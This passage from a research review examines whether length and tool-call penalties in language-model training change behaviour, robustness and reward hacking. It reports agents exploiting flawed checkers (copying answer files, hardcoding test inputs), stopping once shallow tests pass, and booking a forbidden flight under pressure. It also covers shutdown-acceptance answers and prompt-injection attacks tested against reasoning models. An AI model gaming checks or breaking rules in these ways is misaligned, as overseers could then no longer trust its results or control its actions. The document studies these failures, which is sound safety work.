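They also compared Qwen3-4B with its unpenalized counterpart on 100 real user requests from WildBench. An AI judge, which saw only the final answers, rated them for confident falsehoods, confusion, hostile tone, and too much or too little information. Both models scored nearly the same. With 100 requests, though, a fault would have to rise from about 10% of answers to 20% to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A judge of tone and coherence could also miss omitted methods in a long answer. The comparison is decent evidence against a general decline in quality, but weak evidence against occasional skipped work.

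### Agents that stop using tools

An agent that makes fewer tool calls can lose more than a model that writes fewer words, because a search result or a program's output may contain information that the agent can't produce by thinking for longer. *Learning When Not to Act* starts from the opposite problem, that agents rewarded only for success call Python for elementary arithmetic. It argues that a uniform penalty per call cannot separate those calls from necessary ones, and that a strong penalty does the most harm when few of the rollouts for a question succeed.

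Early in training, searching often improves an agent's accuracy too little to make up for a penalty on searching. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 without a search and 0.5 with one. At first the agent searches poorly, and it succeeds 30% of the time with search and 20% without. Searching then earns 0.15 on average and guessing earns 0.20, so the agent learns to search less. With practice, it could have succeeded 80% of the time with search and earned 0.40, but it no longer searches often enough to get that practice. If the developer had added the same penalty after the agent learned to search well, the agent would have kept searching.

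*Learning When Not to Act* proposes two remedies. In each group of sixteen rollouts, at least two must do without tools, which shows whether the model could have answered unaided. The reward then takes account of how hard the question is:

reward = [d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − c_min))] × R

R is the ordinary reward for correctness and format, c is the number of calls in the rollout, c_min is the smallest number in any correct rollout, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The difficulty d is the share of the sixteen rollouts that failed. With β = 0.5, the reward for a correct rollout that used two more calls than c_min falls from 1 to about 0.45 if fourteen of the sixteen rollouts succeeded, but only to about 0.92 if two did. The penalty is therefore weak while the agent is still learning to answer a question and grows as the agent masters it.

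The results support this design only in part. An agent with 7 billion parameters made 18% fewer tool calls on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and it scored higher. But the entire reduction came from questions that require looking things up, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. On mathematics, they rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The agent used a tool about once per problem on GSM8K, as often as on the much harder AIME, even though the original model could solve 90.2% of GSM8K problems without tools. The agent kept its useful searches but hardly learned to recognise problems it could solve on its own.

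Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, put more weight on a correctness gate. Their reward for web-research agents is:

reward = correct × tool score × length score

A wrong answer gets no reward, as under a correct-only length penalty. The correct rollout with the fewest tool calls in its group gets a tool score of 1, and a rollout with twice as many gets 0.54. The length score works the same way. The method was applied to Tongyi-DeepResearch, an existing research agent, first by training it on the most efficient correct rollouts and then by reinforcement learning. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, average calls fell from 20.6 to 10.6 and accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. On XBench-DeepSearch, calls fell from 14.3 to 5.9 and accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.0%. A comparison method that used only prompting reduced calls by only about two and lowered accuracy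 on both benchmarks.

These agents kept using tools, and if their average accuracy rose, most of the calls they dropped were probably wasteful. But the main results do not separate the effect of the efficiency scores from that of extra training, so efficiency pressure may explain only part of any improvement.

Xie and colleagues write that the gate ensures the model never puts brevity above accuracy. As with length penalties, this is true for single answers but not for strategies. Suppose one strategy confirms every finding in a second source, which doubles the calls, and is right 95% of the time, while another skips the confirmation and is right 60% of the time. If both appear among the correct rollouts and have similar lengths, the careful strategy earns an average reward of about 0.51 and the careless one 0.60.

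The formula has another weakness when a correct rollout used no tools. It divides each rollout's excess calls by the fewest calls in any correct rollout, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one rollout guesses the answer correctly without searching, this ratio becomes enormous for any rollout that searched even once, so a correct rollout that searched gets almost no reward, the same as a wrong answer. Lucky guesses should be rare on difficult research questions, but they would be common on questions with only a few plausible answers, and there the gate would not stop an agent from learning to guess.

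### A new goal, a habit or a reasonable reading of the request?

The spelling and refactoring tests help show what had changed in Qwen3-4B, because the researchers varied the situation and observed the model's response. If the model had acquired a goal of finishing with as little work as possible, it should have taken shortcuts under the step-by-step prompt too, for example by reciting only the longer words. Instead it returned to its original method. This is more easily explained as a habit, since training made one way of starting the task more likely and the prompt made the original way more likely again.

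The prompt doesn't rule out a weaker goal, though. It described a way of working, and a model that prefers brevity by default could follow that instruction and still have the preference. A better test would be to tell the model that only accuracy matters, without suggesting a method, although a strong habit could persist even then.

The reordered code is harder to interpret. The model might have represented what the user needed and left out only what seemed redundant. If so, it misread the request, which was for the full code. But the heuristic "stop after the last edit" would produce the same results. In the original order, the last edit came where the old method had been, and the model stopped there. In the new order, there was another edit further down, so the model had to continue. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by placing the edited method in the middle,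 with unchanged methods after it, and telling the model that the output will overwrite the user's only copy of the file. A model tracking the user's needs should then copy everything, while one following the heuristic would still stop at the last edit.

Either explanation counts against a goal of writing as little as possible regardless of the result, because the model kept writing when stopping would have left out a necessary change. The spelling result is harder to explain as a reasonable reading of the request. The user asked for a count of the errors, and no sensible interpretation of that allows missing the only one.

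A model with the goal of saving effort should also save kinds of effort that training never penalized. Xie and colleagues added their length score because they expected an agent penalized only for tool calls to write more, to make up for the information it no longer looked up. Such an agent would be reducing only what the reward penalized, not effort in general. The reverse experiment would test for the goal directly. It would train a model on maths with a length penalty, then give it tools whose use was never penalized and measure whether it uses them less than an otherwise identical model trained without the length penalty.

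## Does efficiency pressure encourage reward hacking?

Arora and Zanette prove that the best possible model always gives the shortest correct answer, but their proof assumes that the checker recognises correct answers. If the checker has a flaw, the same reasoning implies that the best possible model hacks whenever hacking takes fewer tokens than honest work.

### The shortest accepted answer

The proof assumes that the model can give any probability to each item on a fixed list of possible responses, separately for every prompt, so getting better at one problem never makes it worse at another. It also assumes that the list contains at least one correct response to every prompt. As before, a wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 minus a penalty that grows with length.

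Since α is below 1, every correct answer earns more than 0, while a wrong answer earns 0. Moving probability from a wrong answer to a correct one therefore always raises the average reward, and so does moving it from a longer correct answer to a shorter one. So the model with the highest average reward is never wrong and gives only the shortest correct answer to each question. Arora and Zanette acknowledge that they simplified the proof by treating the penalty as a fixed function of length, when in training it depends on the lengths of the answers the model currently gives.

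In the formula, "correct" means only that the checker accepts the answer. Suppose a flawed checker accepts both an honest repair of 800 tokens and a hack of 300. At α = 0, both earn 1, so a model that always hacks scores the same as one that never does. At any α above 0, however small, the hack earns more because it is shorter, so the highest-scoring model always hacks. This is an inference from the proof that Arora and Zanette do not draw. If the hack took 800 tokens and the repair 300, the same penalty would mean that the highest-scoring model always chose the repair.

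Real models can't choose freely among responses, so how often each strategy succeeds also matters. Suppose honest work passes the tests 40% of the time on a hard problem and special-casing passes 95% of the time. Hacking then earns more than twice as much reward on average, even without a length penalty. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), on how models answer frontier science questions, offers the related conjecture that if only the final answer counts, guessing and then verifying the guess always beats giving up.

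An efficiency penalty can change which strategy earns more only if honest work succeeds at least as often as the hack. If both pass 95% of the time, any penalty makes the shorter one earn more. The less reliable the hack is, the stronger the penalty has to be for the hack to earn more. Efficiency pressure should therefore matter most on tasks the model can already do honestly, since on hard tasks the model may have enough reason to hack without it.

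*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* analyses small token penalties using Blackwell optimality, which requires a strategy to be the best one at every sufficiently small penalty. Such a strategy maximises success first and uses length only to break ties. This is reassuring if success means doing the task, but a flawed checker can give a hack the same score as honest work, and the shorter of the two is then preferred.

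Finding a hack can also take longer than using it. An agent that explores the file system until it finds the checker's code produces a long rollout, which a length penalty discourages. Once the agent has learned the hack, it can use it straight away. A length penalty might therefore delay the first hacks but make them spread faster once they appear.

### Agents that hack without a known penalty

Reward hacking often takes less work than doing the task as intended, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses this to detect it. The method cuts off a model's chain of thought at various points, forces an answer, and measures how early the answer earns the reward. When a model is hacking, its answer tends to earn the reward after a small fraction of its reasoning. But this measures how much reasoning the hack needs, and the model may still write a long, plausible derivation around it.

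*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models released in 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks such as searching logs, training a classifier and speeding up code. Every task could be solved honestly. In one task, the agent had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls, but in one run OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two calls.

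The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, exploited flaws in 0.6% of runs. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Thaman treats the comparison as observational because the two models differ in their whole post-training.

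It also does not test efficiency pressure, because Thaman did not vary any penalty on length or tool use. If anything, it suggests that models can learn to hack without such a penalty. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero's reward as having only two parts, accuracy and format.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with larger inputs, decoys, and tighter time and memory limits, but with the same opportunities to cheat. The median number of tool calls in successful honest attempts rose from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose in all thirteen models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% in o3. Thaman concludes that models hack when honest work becomes complex enough relative to the hack. The extra effort may be the reason, but harder tasks also make honest work less likely to succeed, which would favour hacking even if effort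 didn't matter. The tighter limits are the change most like efficiency pressure, but Thaman introduced them together with the larger inputs and decoys.

Some models justified their hacks by the effort they saved. One wrote that looking in the metadata first would be "much more efficient" than scanning the logs. Another wrote that changing a benchmark's settings was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". These explanations may not reflect what caused the behaviour. Even if they do, the models could have learned to value efficiency from human writing, without any penalty for inefficiency in training.

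Thaman then protected the grading files and tightened the checks. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). This fits the proposition, because the length of a hack doesn't matter if the checker rejects it.

*SpecBench* uses visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was at most 21 points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on tasks with a reference solution of more than 25,000 lines.

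Differences in effort could explain this pattern. The reference solutions average about 5,100 lines for the shortest group of tasks and 45,600 for the longest, yet both groups have just over fifty visible tests. A legitimate solution therefore takes about nine times as much code for the longest group, while satisfying the visible tests one by one may take little extra work. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a lookup table, which was probably much less work than writing a real compiler.

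But fifty tests also cover a smaller share of a larger program, so more unintentional mistakes go unnoticed. The gap persisted as agents took more steps to improve their code, and it grew in several settings, so a lack of time doesn't seem to be the main cause. Like Thaman's benchmark, *SpecBench* did not vary an efficiency penalty. Both show that agents produce work that satisfies a checker without doing the task, but not that they do so because doing the task takes more effort.

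Two other results count against saving effort as the main explanation. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with an optional shortcut hidden in the data, and the agents exploited one in 57.1% of runs. In one task, for example, an agent could look up the average outcome for a particular user or device instead of predicting it from the other data. Prasad and colleagues suggest that agents take such shortcuts when they are the easiest way to get a high score. In the two tasks where agents took the shortcut most often, however, it also gave a better public score than any honest method could reach. An agent trying to maximise its score would have taken it even if honest work took no effort.

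*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) measured shortcuts on problems where a model has to work out a general rule. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini took shortcuts more often as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high. If it mainly took shortcuts to save tokens, we would expect the opposite.

### Stopping when the bar seems cleared

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a milder failure, based on experience training and evaluating coding agents. The agents guessed in their chain of thought which tests the evaluation would run, wrote a couple of easy tests, and declared the task done once those passed. They left edge cases unhandled and didn't fully meet the user's requirements.

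Fu does not consider this reward hacking, because the agents didn't alter the checker or hardcode expected values. It is closer to a shortcut as defined earlier. Fu thinks the agent forms a picture of its grader and does just enough to satisfy it. Fu reports that the problem tends to be worse in larger and more capable models, and that forcing the agent to keep working often helps a lot.

Efficiency pressure could encourage reward hacking. If the checker is shallow, a rollout that stops early passes as often as a thorough one and gets a higher reward for being shorter. But Fu doesn't identify a length or step penalty as a cause and gives no measured rates, so the account is useful mainly as a source of hypotheses.

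We can test what such an agent steers towards by changing what it believes about the grader. If its goal is to satisfy the grader, it should work longer after learning that the tests are thorough. If it just has a habit of stopping at the first passing test, learning this should make little difference.

### When the hack is to write more

Some checkers favour long answers. *A Long Way To Go* (2023), a study of reward models fitted to human preferences, traces this bias to imbalances in the preference data and weaknesses in the reward models. A model can hack such a checker by padding its answers, and a length penalty reduces the reward it gains by doing so.

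Zeng and colleagues at Tencent ran into this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on open-ended requests along with maths and science questions. An AI judge scored the answers to the open-ended requests from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, these answers grew rapidly during training, while the chain of thought before them stayed about the same length. The researchers concluded that the model was exploiting the judge's tendency to give longer answers higher scores instead of learning to reason.

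They added a two-part length penalty for the open-ended requests. The first part starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the chain of thought, and rises steadily to its maximum when the answer is 2,048 tokens longer. The second part starts when the answer exceeds 1,024 tokens and reaches its maximum at about 4,096. Together they can take 4 points off the judge's score. The model trained with the penalty wrote shorter answers than the one trained without it, and its chain of thought grew as its answers grew.

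So a length penalty can curb a hack, but this one is an unusual efficiency pressure. A model can avoid the first part of the penalty by reasoning for longer, and the model's responses still grew over training. The penalty mostly corrects the judge's bias. The comparison also measured only length, so it doesn't show how much the answers improved. The penalty was not enough by itself. When the researchers trained only on open-ended requests, with the penalty in place, both the reasoning and the answers grew abnormally after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150.

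*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a simpler case. A model had to name the emotions in a recording. The metric did not penalize redundant synonyms, so listing more words improved the chance of a match, and the model learned to produce long lists. The researchers then scaled the reward according to how many emotion words the model listed compared with the reference answer.

These rewards vary with quality, so the proposition does not strictly cover them, but the same logic applies. A length penalty discourages hacks that need extra text and encourages hacks that shorten the output. A developer who adds one to stop padding should also check whether the model has started leaving things out.

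### Scarcity without training

Researchers can also put agents under pressure during use. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks in which following the rules conflicted with achieving the goal. In one, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9:00 without booking a flight, but the fastest train arrived five hours too late. After trying the alternatives, the agent booked a flight and called it an exception.

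Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its success at the user's goal rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following fell further, from 0.692 to 0.468, but its success rate also fell, so breaking rules did not always help agents achieve the user's goal.

These results do not settle whether efficiency pressure in training encourages hacking. Jiang and Tang didn't train any models, so their experiment shows how existing models react to a situation. They also combined scarce resources with other kinds of pressure, such as failing tools and urgent requests. In the Tokyo case, scarcity alone wasn't enough to make the agent break the rules. When they removed the urgency, it correctly refused, even though no permitted route met the deadline.

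Jiang and Tang distinguish this behaviour from reward hacking, because the goal and the rules were clear and the agents broke the rules anyway. A length penalty also differs from an impossible deadline, because the model can still complete the task honestly, for slightly less reward.

Tight budgets when a model is in use could still matter indirectly for training. If such budgets make rule-breaking more common during training and the checker doesn't detect it, the algorithm has more rule-breaking to reinforce.

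### An experiment that would isolate the penalty

No published experiment seems to have trained copies of the same model in an environment with a known hack and varied only the efficiency penalty. Researchers have already built most of what such an experiment would need. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, the project behind the spelling and refactoring tests, trained Qwen3-4B with and without a length penalty, but on maths problems without a planted flaw. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* used the same model to compare ways to prevent hacking in a coding environment where it could overwrite the tests.

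*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports training two copies of a model under identical conditions except for the checker. One checker looked only at whether the proposed rule gave the right results, while the other also tested the rule on an equivalent version of the problem. Shortcuts emerged only with the first checker. The missing experiment on efficiency pressure could follow the same design, but keep the flawed checker in every run and vary the length penalty instead.

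The experiment should also vary the length of the hack. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has studied reward hacking by planting an arbitrary keyword that earns reward, which makes every hack easy to detect. An experimenter could replace the keyword with a passage of adjustable length, so that the hack takes half as many tokens as honest work in some runs, the same number in others, and twice as many in the rest. For more realistic hacks, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes 26 kinds of exploit, from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the inputs used to compute the expected outputs.

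If the penalty works by giving the shorter strategy more reward, it should increase hacking when the hack is shorter than the honest solution, have little effect when the lengths are equal, and reduce hacking when the hack is longer. If it instead makes honest work less reliable, for example by cutting useful reasoning, it should increase hacking in all three cases. Including both easy and hard problems would test the earlier prediction that the penalty matters most where honest work already succeeds.

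The experimenter could first train the model briefly on examples so that it hacks in about 5% of rollouts, then start every run from that model. Otherwise, the model might never try the hack, in which case no length penalty could strengthen it, or one run might discover it by luck and differ from the others for reasons unrelated to length. A separate set of runs without this preparation would show whether a length penalty delays discovery of the hack.

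The run without a penalty must also be free of hidden efficiency pressure. Arora and Zanette's software shortened answers even at α = 0. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* changed how its algorithm normalised rewards to reduce a length-dependent bias, after its model's explanations had collapsed. The experimenter should remove such biases and avoid dividing advantages by each group's standard deviation, because this can make a small α act like a large one. Another set of runs could add random bonuses of the same size as the penalty, to check whether extra variation in the reward alone changes the rate of hacking. Each condition needs several random starting points, since Lee and colleagues' two identical runs ended so differently.

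A program can count uses of a planted hack, but more realistic hacks are harder to detect. *EvilGenie* found that an AI judge was highly effective at recognising clear cases and that held-out tests added little, but *SpecBench* suggests that held-out tests can reveal a lot when they combine features in new ways. Using both an AI judge and held-out tests would be safer, with people reviewing a sample of the results.

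A higher rate of hacking would show only a change in behaviour. To test whether the goal had also changed, the experimenter could use the method described earlier for the Roman numeral agent, and move all the trained copies to new tasks that block the familiar hack but allow a different, longer one. An agent that aims to pass the checker has no reason to prefer the longer hack to honest work unless the hack is more reliable, so on some of the new tasks honest work should often fail and the hack should always pass. If the copies trained under a penalty switched to the new hack on those tasks more often than the copies trained without one, efficiency pressure would have strengthened a goal of passing the checker as well as a particular way of cheating.

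## When does efficiency pressure make behaviour more robust?

There is a serious argument that efficiency pressure makes behaviour more robust. A strategy that uses more information or takes more steps depends on more conditions staying as they were in training, and any of them can change later. If training penalises each input and step, it should keep only those that increase reward by more than the penalty, so the resulting strategy should have fewer ways to fail.

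### Paying for information

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, developed this argument for simulated robots and cars. They penalised an agent for each bit of information it took from its observations, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A lane-keeping system, for example, receives millions of bits from its camera but needs only the few that describe the car's position in its lane.

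Their method, RPC, trains an encoder that turns each observation s into an internal representation z, a predictor that guesses the next z from the previous one and the action taken, and a policy that chooses actions from z. The reward at each step is:

adjusted reward = ordinary reward − λ × [log φ(z | s) − log m(z | previous z, previous action)]

Here φ is the probability of z after the agent sees the observation, m is the probability the predictor gave z beforehand, and λ is the penalty per bit. The bracket measures how much the observation added to what the agent could already predict. The algorithm adjusts λ during training to keep the agent within a chosen limit on bits.

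Suppose the car ahead can be in any of eight positions and the encoder always identifies the right one, so φ = 1. If the predictor considers all eight equally likely, the observation takes 3 bits. If it gives the true position a probability of one half, the observation takes 1 bit, and if it is certain of the true position, the observation takes none. An agent can therefore use fewer bits by predicting better or by choosing situations that are easier to predict. If overtaking brought 0.5 extra reward but took 8 extra bits, it would stop being worthwhile once λ, the penalty per bit, exceeded 0.0625.

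In a driving simulation that rewarded speed and penalised collisions, agents on tighter bit budgets overtook fewer cars. When the researchers made overtaking impossible, an agent on a tight budget stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front, avoiding the closer distances at which driving took more bits.

The pressure here changed which situations the agent sought out, even though this made it slower and the ordinary reward favoured speed. This preference for predictable situations could be the beginning of a goal, but to count as one it would have to persist in settings unlike the training, including some where predictability is useless. Eysenbach and colleagues did not test whether it does.

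"Robust Predictable Control" (RPC) tested robustness by training agents in one environment and then changing it. When observations were deleted at random, RPC agents filled the gaps with predictions and did better than the alternatives if many were missing. On a simulated walking robot called Ant, agents that used few bits coped better with a heavier body, a more slippery surface and deliberately misleading observations. Agents that used three bits or more flipped over under adversarial changes to the robot's movement, while those that used fewer stayed upright.

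The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent that uses C bits of information from its observations per episode loses at most R_max × √(C/2) if it has to act without observations, where R_max is the highest possible total reward. At C = 2 the bound equals R_max, so the agent could lose all its reward. An agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation reaches 2 bits after about seven observations. They acknowledge that low-bit agents often get less reward on the task they trained on.

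Later work confirms both the benefit and the drawback. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) compared RPC with SAC, the standard algorithm it extends, on six movement tasks with twenty random starting points each. When the robots were made 50% heavier, RPC kept 78.7% of its normal score and SAC kept 73.2%. But RPC's normal score for making a humanoid walk was only 53, against 317 for SAC. With mild noise in the observations, RPC lost a slightly smaller share of its score than SAC but still did worse overall, averaging 0.57 on a common scale against SAC's 0.72.

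The method that You and colleagues propose penalises unpredictable actions instead of the use of information. It beat SAC's average score on all six tasks, reached 479 on the humanoid, and kept 80.3% of its score with the heavier robots. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) similarly penalises unpredictability in the sequence of situations an agent passes through. The result therefore depends on what the developer penalises. In games like poker, where a good player has to be unpredictable, You and colleagues expect their penalty to do harm.

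### A cheap proxy can be predictable too

The information-cost argument works only if the information an agent gives up is unimportant, but that information may be what distinguishes the intended outcome from a proxy.

Suppose a robot should restock a shelf only if it is empty, and in training the shelf is empty at noon on 95% of days. A robot that restocks at noon without looking is right 95% of the time and gets no information from the clock, because the time is perfectly predictable. A robot that looks is always right, but it gets 0.07 bits of information when the shelf is empty, as expected, and 4.3 bits when it is full, for an average of about 0.29. If a right decision earns a reward of 1, looking adds 0.05 on average, so relying on the clock scores higher once λ, the penalty per bit, exceeds about 0.17.

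The robot that follows the clock uses a heuristic that a broken camera can't disrupt, but if customers start shopping in the evening, it will restock full shelves every day. Efficiency pressure has made it more robust to noise in its observations but less robust to real changes that a working camera would show.

The RPC tests don't cover this second kind of change. A heavier or more slippery Ant still has the same task, and its training included no misleading cue that stood in for that task. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a result about generalisation, but only for new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments, where a proxy that worked in training would keep working.

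### Too little reasoning and too much

A length penalty applies to the text a language model writes, not to the information it takes in. The argument for robustness is therefore slightly different, namely that each extra step gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models repeatedly, varying the kind and strength of length control. The methods included Arora and Zanette's reward and ALP, which penalises length more on problems the model usually solves. In many comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. With its best length penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 using about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% using over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

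In one of the models, doubling the limit used in testing to 64,000 tokens left the pattern in place, so running past the limit doesn't fully explain why long answers failed. Giving every version the same computing time didn't remove the pattern either, so the shortest answers didn't do badly only because the model had processed fewer tokens in training.

To find out what goes wrong, they sampled many answers to each problem and recorded the most common one. The accuracy of the most common answer kept rising with length, even where the average accuracy of single answers fell. In three of the four main comparisons, the share of answers that differed from the most common one was lowest near the best length and higher on both sides. In the fourth, it rose steadily with length.

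Some invented numbers show how the two measures combine. Suppose a very brief model's most common answer is right on 50% of problems, and 60% of its attempts give that answer. For a model that writes at medium length the figures are 70% and 90%, and for a long-winded one 80% and 70%. If we ignore the occasional right answer that isn't the most common one, the three models are right in 30%, 63% and 56% of attempts. The brief model's most common answer is often wrong. The long-winded model's is usually right, but its attempts depart from that answer more often than the medium-length model's do.

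So a length penalty can make a model more reliable by reducing this scatter, at least for a user who takes only one answer. A user who can generate many answers and pick the most common one would still do better with the long-winded model.

The best length also depends on the task. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, two of the three models kept improving over the whole range of lengths. Qwen3-1.7B's score, for example, rose from 27.4% to 35.6%. On the other benchmarks, the same model did at least as well without a length penalty as with the best penalty.

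A model that already writes very little has no scatter of this kind for efficiency pressure to remove. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model whose answers to GSM8K problems averaged only 78 tokens. The reward subtracted 0.005 for every token, so a typical correct answer lost about 0.39 of its reward of 1. After 50 training steps, the answers averaged 29 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6% because the penalty had removed work the model needed.

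More consistent behaviour is an improvement only if the most common response is a good one. If a model usually exploits a flawed checker and occasionally does the task properly, a penalty that makes its behaviour more consistent could stop it from doing the task properly at all.

### Reasoning that drifts

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divided models' errors into bias and variance. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has high bias, and one that picks a different option each time has high variance. A model that competently pursues a wrong goal should show high bias, because it repeatedly produces the same bad outcome.

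Among attempts at the same question, variance made up a much larger share of the error in those longer than the median, although accuracy was about the same. Larger reasoning budgets, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced variance's share of the error in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Attempts that run long on their own therefore seems to differ from attempts that are long because a developer allowed more reasoning.

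This favours penalties like Arora and Zanette's, which compare attempts at the same problem and so apply to the ones that drifted. A low fixed cutoff also prevents long attempts at hard problems. But if an attempt runs long because the model is confused, even a well-targeted penalty could teach the model to stop sooner while still confused.

Hägele and colleagues expect that when capable models fail at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the score in their tasks matched what the designers wanted, and they worry that bias would come to dominate where it does not. Flawed checkers create this kind of mismatch between the score and what the designers want.

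Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. They varied reasoning length either by asking for different reasoning budgets or by having each model answer five times and ranking the answers by length.

In the simplest task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. The models' reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

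Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to the true grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. The shortcut hypothesis would lead us to expect the opposite, that longer reasoning reduces reliance on proxies. Showing the model some real students with their grades largely corrected the problem, so the extra reasoning did harm mainly when the model had no evidence to test its ideas against.

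On logic puzzles, the decline was stronger and more consistent when models chose their own reasoning length than when researchers requested a budget. In their longest attempts, the models tried one hypothesis after another and doubted deductions that were already sound. These results fit the idea that unfocused reasoning does more harm than a larger budget for thinking.

Longer reasoning did not hurt performance on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, so these failures occur only under particular conditions. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) suggests that distraction is one of them. When the prompt contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark it tested. Without it, longer answers did better on two benchmarks and worse on two others.

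Gema and colleagues also asked models about being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose answers that accepted shutdown 60% of the time with short reasoning and 47% with long reasoning. OpenAI's o3 accepted it slightly more often with longer reasoning, rising from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 barely changed. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

These are answers to multiple-choice questions, not attempts to avoid a shutdown, so they don't establish a goal of self-preservation. Sonnet 4 often wrote that the preference it described might not be real. The answers also don't show that training for brevity would remove such a preference if it existed. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to simply deny having any feelings about the matter. A length penalty might make that denial more common without changing whatever produced the longer answers.

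### Reasoning that protects

The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked the company's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how long the models reasoned. The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks.

In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker filled the passage with dozens of examples in which the answer was always 42. The attack often worked when the model reasoned briefly, but its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model had to read.

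Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. They needed close to 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the improvement was not smooth.

More reasoning didn't always make the model more robust. In some of the arithmetic tests, attacks at first became more successful as the model reasoned more, because it needed a little reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all. When the rules were ambiguous, attackers found wordings that didn't clearly break them, and more reasoning hardly helped. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule only if the model knows the rule and can tell its instructions from the material it is reading.

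The researchers also used a prompt to get o1-mini to think less, which made it considerably more vulnerable. However, at all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of attempts than in those of median length. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which a larger reasoning allowance helped on average but attempts that ran far beyond the usual length did worse.

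*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that extra reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust when the attacker could see their intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning did not protect Claude from manipulated images when Claude relied on descriptions written by another model that the manipulation had already fooled.

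### What a change at use can tell us about training

Gema and Zaremba's experiments kept the models' parameters fixed and varied how much the models wrote. Training with a length penalty changes the parameters, and could teach a model to make a check in fewer words, make it only in suspicious cases, or stop making it. Experiments with fixed parameters can show that a piece of reasoning matters, but not which of these changes a length penalty would produce.

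In a comparison by Zeng and colleagues, shortening a model's reasoning through instructions and through training had different effects on safety. Qwen3-8B responded safely to 68.8% of harmful requests. Adding "Be concise." to its instructions lowered this to 63.0%, and training it with L1's exact length target lowered it to 58.8%. But on harmful tasks that required several steps with tools, the instruction lowered the completion rate from 55.5% to 52.0%, while the training raised it to 61.7%.

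The same training also slightly improved the model's recognition of unanswerable questions, from 75.8% to 79.0%. In a smaller model, L1 hardly affected safety but reduced recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%, so these results show no consistent effect.

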